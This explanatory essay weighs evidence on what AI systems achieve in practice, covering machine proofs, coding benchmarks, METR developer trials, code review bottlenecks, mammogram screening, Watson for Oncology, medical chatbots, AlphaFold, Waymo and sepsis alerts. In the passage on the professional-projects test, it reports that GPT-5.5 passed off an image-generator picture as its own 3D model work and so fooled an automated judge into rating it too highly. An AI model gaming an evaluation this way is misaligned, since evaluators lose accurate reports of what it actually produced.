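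In September OpenAI announced that its models had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations every day to describe how fluids such as water and air move, but mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed at some point. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank points out that people gave the machines both the problem and the history of earlier work on it, but he still calls the result an achievement, "full stop".

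OpenAI's October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but it was harder to interpret. As Marcus complained, the company had disclosed almost nothing about its method, so nobody outside could work out a success rate. If the system had tried 400 problems, full or partial solutions to 372 would mean that it could make progress on almost any question of that kind. If it had tried 10,000, the same manuscripts would mean that it could make progress on fewer than 4% of them. Either would be remarkable, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on the system would want to know which it was.

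In November Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it amounts to a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate's error grows no faster than about the square root of *x* times the logarithm of *x*. Below one million, for instance, the formula gives roughly 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498. People had checked an enormous number of cases by computer, but such checks could not prove the hypothesis.

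### Whether the skill extends beyond mathematics

Several of these results came after the best-known warning about them, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). A working group of sixteen, most of them mathematicians, drafted it over eight months after a conference in the Netherlands and published it on 2 June 2026. More than 150 professors backed it at the start, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

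Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the group told governments that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and advised them to consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases. The declaration opens by accepting that AI may already have begun a significant chapter in the history of mathematics, so Futurism went too far in reading the warning as doubt that AI had transformed the field. Anyone who read the declaration in June as a forecast that AI would not solve famous problems had been proved wrong by September.

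The group's more lasting objection is that companies use particular mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning ability of the products they sell. Computer-checked proofs appeal to AI developers because they supply almost unlimited feedback for training, and the group notes that this strategy often assumes that skill at proving theorems will extend to other kinds of reasoning. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not test that assumption.

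Frank thinks the assumption is mostly false. Mathematics has formal rules, as chess does, so he thinks it was always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. The rest of science studies a messy physical world, where progress begins with experiments whose results nobody can work out by thinking alone. His point about experiments is strong, and Amodei accepts a version of it, but the comparison with chess makes the proofs sound more predictable than they were. Computers had followed formal rules for some seventy years without proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hard part was picking a promising line of argument from a vast number of valid ones, and an engineer looking for a fault in a bridge design has to do something similar.

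Giving the models other work is a better way to find out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily business of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small organisation, and a model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee time. But these were among the strongest models on sale that November.

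The Center for AI Safety, which helped make *Humanity's Last Exam*, also has a test built from projects that paid professionals have already completed, such as floor plans and 3D models. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. When the Center released the test, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, according to Human Progress' repost of *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. So AI is improving quickly at this kind of work too, from a very low start.

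Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an AI agent that opens both versions and judges whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center tuned the agent until its ratings agreed with the human judges' ratings of four earlier systems, but it then rated two newer models far too highly (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). One of these models, GPT-5.5, had made an attractive picture of a building with an image generator instead of from its own 3D model.

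### Code that passes its tests

Software falls between a proof, which a program can check, and a floor plan, which people have to judge. SWE-bench Verified, for several years one of the most quoted tests of AI programming, uses 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and try to improve. A program marks an AI's fix as correct if the repaired software passes a set of tests. In the actual projects, a fix also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

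METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 fixes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and 47 fixes by people, without telling them who or what had written each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human fixes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time, which shows how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose fixes passed review 34% of the time scored 50%.

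On that scale, maintainers would have refused about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some refusals were about style or a project's conventions, and others were because the fix broke another part of the program or didn't solve the problem. Anyone who took a score of 60% to mean that AI could resolve 60% of real bug reports would have been badly misled.

METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer could try again after reading the reviewer's comments, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak signs that the share of fixes maintainers would accept was growing more slowly than the test scores, but the pattern disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best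 of their time.

### The 2025 trial

Even a perfect fix helps a developer only if getting it from the AI takes less time than writing it. The most quoted evidence on this comes from a randomised trial by METR researchers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses a tool, or on which tasks, so that any difference in the results can be attributed to the tool.

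METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

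Listing the tasks first was important. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, because it writes wordy code or because developers split a job into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues instead fixed the tasks in advance and measured the change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

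Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the data are consistent with anything from a trivial delay to a severe one, but not with a gain. Comparing average times directly gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but the AI group had by chance received slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

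The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would take two hours without AI, they thought they had taken about an hour and 36 minutes with it, but they had really taken about two hours and 23 minutes. Specialists guessed no better, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged AI's effect rather than the work itself. They had recorded their own time on each task without noticing the pattern.

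The researchers labelled the developers' activities in screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help, they already knew the projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done on those projects.

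Several of those reasons would not apply to beginners or to people starting a small program from scratch, and the researchers said that AI might well save them a lot of time. They also expected better models to change the result. The study had only sixteen participants, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The finding about belief has held up better than the one about speed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found that opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements included many more neutral and negative results. So surveys in which developers say AI makes them faster are poor evidence that it does.

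### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and abandoned the design six months later (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and with AI their tasks now took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

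METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the most likely to stay away. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

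An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes and makes no difference to the other six, so using it on everything saves 30% of the time. If the developer keeps three of the four faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take an average of about 54 minutes with AI, and the measured saving is 11%.

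Developers probably also held back tasks in the first study, though on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore overstate how much AI slowed these developers' work as a whole.

However, refusing to work without AI doesn't prove that AI saves time. The developers in the first trial believed AI had saved them time, and they were wrong. People may also prefer AI because the work feels easier, even when it takes as long, and Becker and colleagues found some signs of this in 2025. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

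Readers have nonetheless drawn firm conclusions from the follow-up in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. The two intervals overlap a little, so chance could explain some of the change, but the 2025 result can't be assumed to describe current tools.

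Developers in the follow-up who had AI agents also chose different work, a problem that better recruitment would not solve. METR has since distinguished three kinds of gain: on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of what they produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer used to spend five days a week fixing bugs. AI doesn't speed up the bug fixes, but it lets the developer make in one day a set of charts that would once have taken ten. The developer now spends four days on bugs and one on charts. There is no gain on the old tasks, but the gain on the new mixture looks very large, because the week contains 14 days' worth of work by the old standard. If the charts are worth only a little more to the company than the missing day of bug fixes, the value of the developer's work has hardly changed. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers,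 their median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gave reasons to doubt that figure.

In a November 2026 pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR got round the refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

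That is a large difference between two models from the same company and year, and developers were assigned to them at random rather than choosing for themselves. But the result doesn't show how either model compares with working by hand. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a clock can measure exactly what the developers were trying to improve. Few jobs in an ordinary software company have a target that simple.

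### From more code to more software

Companies care more about how much working software they get than about how fast their developers finish a task. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work from the first line of code to the finished product at 718 firms. They used records covering about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The firms began using AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same months at firms that had not. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. They argue that this is a reasonable assumption because much of the difference in timing came from how long each firm took over security checks, legal approval and trials.

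Assistants, which suggest code as a person types, raised the number of lines written by about 12%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Agents raised the number of lines by 30% and the number of pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review, by 23%. Chen and Stratton also counted the tasks and whole projects that firms marked as finished. Firms mark a task as finished once its code is in use. Those increases were small and could have been chance. For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

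If finished tasks became bigger, a simple count would miss some of the gain. Chen and Stratton tested for this by training a program to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change. They found no clear effect on employment either. Their limit of 12% still leaves room for a useful gain, and large projects that firms began with agents in early 2026 may not have been finished by March. But on these figures, much of the extra code did not result in more software.

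They trace the loss to code review, in which a second developer reads a change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Suppose that a team writes 40 changes a week and its reviewers can check 40. With agents, the team writes 52. The reviewers still approve 40, so the team delivers no more than before, and the queue grows by 12 changes a week. After ten weeks, 120 changes are waiting, which is three weeks' work for the reviewers. If each change also takes 10% longer to review, perhaps because its author understands it less well, the reviewers get through only about 36 a week, so the team delivers about 10% less than before despite writing 30% more.

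In the office example with letters, Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps take as long as before. Chen and Stratton's model adds that AI can slow the next step by changing the quality of the work that reaches it. The model also suggests that a firm could have developers use the time they save on writing code to review more of it. That works only if they know enough about each other's code to judge it.

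Microsoft's results look better at first. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company offered them two agents, Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months. A pull request is merged into the product's code only after it passes review, so reviewers accepted the extra code.

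The 24% is close to Chen and Stratton's 23% for pull requests, and the two results support each other as measurements of how much code people write with agents. Neither figure counts finished products, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. All three work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools, and the engineers chose whether to use the tools. Most of the engineers already had other AI assistance, so the 24% is what agents added beyond that.

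In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there. The firm came close to the target, but only in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI and then improved with practice. The changes also became larger, so the developers had not raised the count just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were concentrated in newer code and hardly appeared in the oldest, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found in old, complicated projects.

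The load on each reviewer doubled. Within months, automatic reviewers were covering more of the changes than people were, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm may have been reviewing too carefully before, and He and colleagues offer some support for that, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. But the faults may also not have surfaced yet. Figures from the analytics company Faros AI, which *Vibe Coding* cites, are more worrying. Across 22,000 developers, the gains in individual output persisted until at least May 2026, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster.

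A firm can therefore remove the review bottleneck by reviewing less, and its output figures will look excellent for a while. He and colleagues warn that once a company turns a measure into a target, it may no longer measure the same thing. They also regard this firm as close to a best case, because it was keen on AI and didn't limit how much its staff could spend on it.

### When the work is finished

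Many published theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis. When the proof of the hypothesis passed its checks, those theorems no longer needed the assumption, and nobody had to buy the proof, install it or retrain staff. For a question like this, the checked proof is the finished product. Reviewers still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, but only once.

Some mathematicians would object, much as DeMillo and Lipton do, that a theorem is not the product. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine learning company, recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it must be true and finding the definitions that made it simple to state. Those definitions helped him solve a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He thinks the profession has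 long rewarded proofs, although its real product is understanding.

If Bessis is right, a machine-made proof that nobody understands is more like unreviewed code, because people still have work to do before they get what they wanted from it. But the proof is at least correct, and other mathematicians can rely on it in the meantime. Code that has passed its tests may still contain faults the tests did not look for. Someone has to review it, connect it to the rest of the product, release it and keep it working when other parts change.

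New software is also only useful if customers want it. Chen and Stratton could count the tasks that firms finished, but not how many of the new features anybody used. With an agent, a developer can now build in an afternoon a feature that would not have been worth a week's work. Some of these features are good ideas that used to take too long to build, but others are features nobody needs, which leave the firm with more code to maintain.

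## Medicine, driverless cars and predictions about people

Outside mathematics and software, a program can rarely check an AI's answer. Researchers have to wait to see whether a tumour appears or a car crashes, and study how the system performs when people use it. Such tests can take years, but they measure benefit more directly than exam scores do.

### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016, Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists and predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the following decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 radiology jobs were open in May 2026.

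Headcount is weaker evidence than pay, because the number of training places limits how many radiologists there can be. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study in which the number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 for every 100,000 people. If software were doing most of the work, hospitals would hardly need to raise pay each year to hire radiologists. The number of scans has also grown, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the present shortage would be worse.

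Hinton was more accurate about the software than about the profession. Knowable Magazine credits him with predicting that machines would match or exceed doctors at reading images. About three quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis. He still thought the general direction was right, according to The Decoder, but said AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

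Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, where staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. Under Amdahl's law, software that did all the interpreting instantly would let them handle about 56% more work (1 ÷ 0.64), but growing demand could absorb that gain within a couple of decades. Radiologists who read scans from home and never meet a patient probably spend more of their time interpreting images, so their jobs are more exposed.

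The law also protects radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists, a view that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports and disputes. The fact that radiologists still have jobs doesn't show that Katz is wrong, because hospitals would have to employ them even if he were right. A trial in which software takes over some of their reading is a better test.

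### The Swedish screening trial

Doctors had good reason to distrust software for mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. The FDA approved an early kind in 1998, after experiments in which radiologists found more cancers with it than without it. By 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which the seven clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In another experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while specialists without them found 68%. Many seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that the scan was clean.

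The MASAI trial tested a newer system in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readers or AI-supported reading. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which was used to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%.

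Finding more cancers at screening is good only if the women benefit, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

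The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than two readers, and defined "much worse" in advance as 20% more interval cancers. The result narrowly passed that test. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer in the trial, 82 with AI support against 93 with two readers, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists in the trial found 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without it. Adding the interval cancers gives 420 in one group and 355 in the other. Because the groups were randomly assigned, they should have had about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra 65 were probably present but undetected in the comparison group too. The next round of screening may catch some of them in time, while others may grow too slowly ever to do harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*,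 written by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

Whether or not the software saves lives, it cut Swedish radiologists' reading by nearly half without any sign that the women screened were worse off. Recalls of healthy women did not rise meaningfully. This is a real benefit in a profession short of staff, and many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

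### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson never had a test like that. After the system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, on Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual patients. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients.

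The evidence for Watson for Oncology came mostly from comparing its advice with doctors' decisions. At Manipal Hospitals in India, it agreed with a panel of specialists on 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. The comparison didn't measure whether patients lived longer, and a tool that agrees with specialists gives them little they didn't already have. It might have helped a hospital with no specialists, which would have been worth testing directly.

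In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. Developers had trained the system largely on invented patients, with treatments based on the preferences of a few Sloan Kettering doctors, rather than on real patients' records and outcomes. In one test case, a man was already bleeding badly, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The hospital said no real patient had received that advice. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022.

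### A chatbot in the hands of a patient

Today's language models contain far more medical knowledge than Watson did, and the public uses them without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether that knowledge helps people who ask for it, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man getting a severe headache after a night out. Nearly 1,300 volunteers had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to use one of three chatbots or whatever method they would normally use.

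When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but volunteers using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds that people who relied mostly on search engines did so over 40% of the time. The chatbot users were right about what to do next about 44% of the time, no better than the others.

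Most of the loss happened in the conversation, where people gave their symptoms in pieces, left out important ones and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Small changes in wording mattered too. Two volunteers described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One wrote that their worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and the chatbot told them to get help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the chatbot said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room.

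The volunteers were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. The models also date from late 2024. A newer chatbot that asked better questions could close some of the gap, but only a new trial could show how much. The 95% figure, though, makes the chatbots look more useful than they were. Even when given the whole scenario, they chose the right course of action only about 56% of the time, and a patient needs the right action more than the name of the disease. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that developers should test chatbots with real users before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

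### AlphaFold and the drugs that follow

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, passed an unusually rigorous test. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask competitors to predict protein shapes from their amino acid chains. Laboratories have measured these shapes but not yet published them, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 for accuracy, where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists all over the world use them.

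A protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that will stick to it, which is an early step in making a drug. But the drug may still be poisonous, or the protein may matter little to the disease. Companies that use AI to find or design drugs have therefore had mixed results in people. The British company Exscientia announced in 2020 that the first AI-designed drug had entered human trials, and its partner dropped the drug after the first phase.

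In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly from Boston Consulting Group, reviewed the trials of molecules that AI had helped to discover. Between 80% and 90% had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly checks safety, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which first checks whether a drug works, about 40% had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small.

Phase 2 matters so much because it has the lowest pass rate. In industry figures for 2011 to 2020, about 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% passed phase 2, 58% passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of those that passed all three, so about 8% of the drugs that entered trials reached patients (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91). If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 85% and changed nothing else, about 13% would reach them. That would be valuable, but far short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up, which depends on AI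 finding drugs with large effects.

The most encouraging result so far comes from rentosertib, a drug for which Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 2025 trial in China, 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo lost about 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily show a smaller effect. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with heavy use of computer simulation, succeeded in two phase 3 trials. People disagree about whether to count it as an AI drug, since much of the simulation relied on physics.

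### Driverless cars

Carmakers and technology companies made specific forecasts about driverless cars in the 2010s, and missed them. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, and John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride company Lyft, expected self-driving cars to carry most of its passengers within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Cruise, owned by General Motors, did launch a driverless taxi, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

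Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has come closest to keeping the promise of driverless cars. Its September launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it gave 1.53 million driverless rides that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

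In September 2026 Waymo published its own comparison of its driverless cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. Over 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, it reported 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

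Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but outsiders can check many of them. The company has to report crashes to federal safety authorities, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research, done partly with the insurance company Swiss Re, has passed peer review. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to check, because people often don't report minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Serious crashes rarely go unreported, and Waymo's advantage is larger for those, so bad estimates of minor crashes are unlikely to explain the result.

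Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have about three in 270 million miles, and a difference of one or two could be luck. Waymo also drives only on city roads that it has mapped, and it stopped using freeways for more than two months in the summer of 2026. Its record therefore doesn't show how a driverless car would do on an icy country road.

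The benefit to passengers is smaller than the crash rate suggests, because Waymo's cars often drive empty. Hubbard found that 47.9% of their miles in California between July and September carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. If a car has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile but drives nearly two miles for each one with a passenger, it has about 65% fewer per passenger mile than someone driving their own car, which is still an excellent record. This estimate is rough because it applies California's empty miles to crash figures from five cities. Ordinary taxis also drive empty, so Waymo compares better with them than with private cars.

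The cars also rely on remote staff, who helped them about four times for every 100 rides. Waymo succeeded by choosing its cities, mapping them, driving in them first with a specialist in the car, and keeping people on call. Most forecasts in the 2010s were about cars that would go anywhere. The driving in Waymo's safety analysis took years to accumulate, but Americans drive the same distance in about 45 minutes.

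### Families and sepsis

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues at Princeton designed the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest Narayanan described in his snake oil lecture, to give prediction the best chance of succeeding. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since their children's births around 2000. In 2017 Salganik's team gave contestants the data collected up to age nine, with some results from age 15, and kept the remaining results secret. The contestants had to predict six things at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The contest received valid predictions from 160 teams.

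Salganik's team scored each prediction with a version of the statistic R²:

*R²* = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. The simple formula that nearly matched the best entries used three facts about the mother and one about the child at age nine.

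More computing power may not improve these forecasts, because the later illnesses and job losses that Narayanan and Kapoor point to are in nobody's records. Suppose 100 families look the same in every recorded detail, and 30 of them will face eviction next year after an illness or job loss. The best possible forecast is a 30% risk for each family. A larger model can't identify the 30, because nothing in its data distinguishes them from the other 70. Computing power can improve a forecast up to the limit set by the data, but only new data can raise that limit.

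New data sometimes improve predictions about people. Danish researchers trained a model called life2vec on national records of health, jobs and income covering about six million people. In 2023 they reported that it could predict, with about 78% accuracy, whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. But half the people in the test group had died. In the general population, very few people of that age die in any four years, so most of those the model flagged would survive. Death is also easier to predict than eviction, because signs of illness often appear in the records first.

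Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leaves signs in a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, sold a program that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where the score is the chance that the program ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5.

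In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the alert on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. It scored 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis but went off during 18% of all stays, with seven false alarms for every correct one. Another Michigan team later found that the program scored 0.87 when they counted its predictions throughout a stay, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor first ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. Much of its apparent skill came from signs in the data that doctors already suspected an infection. Epic disputed the 2021 study's methods and later revised the program so that each hospital could train it on its own patients.

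Sepsis alerts can apparently work. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2022 that patients died less often when staff confirmed an alert from the researchers' system within three hours than when staff took longer, a relative reduction of about 19%. The comparison was not randomised, and wards that respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways. But the researchers studied the system in use at five hospitals and counted deaths, which Epic had not done before selling its alert widely.

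### Narrow tasks, tested where people use them

The mammogram software, AlphaFold and Waymo's cars each do one job, and people could measure whether they did it well. The same was true of Epic's alert, but it still failed, because a program that works on one set of records can fail at another hospital. Mousa reports that the accuracy of radiology software can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. Of the FDA-cleared models in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A buyer therefore needs results from its own patients, or at least from several similar sites.

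Most radiology programs look for one condition in one kind of image, which also limits their benefit. A hospital would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work and would have to check each one separately. This is slow and expensive, and it is one reason radiology still has a shortage of doctors despite having more than a thousand cleared devices.

Chatbots avoid that limit by answering almost any question, which makes their results much harder to count. ChatGPT gets more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News. Some of the answers almost certainly send people to hospital in time, and others persuade people to stay at home when they shouldn't. The Oxford study can't show which happens more often because its volunteers were acting out somebody else's symptoms. Researchers would have to follow real patients for months to find out.

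## Company profits, jobs and national productivity

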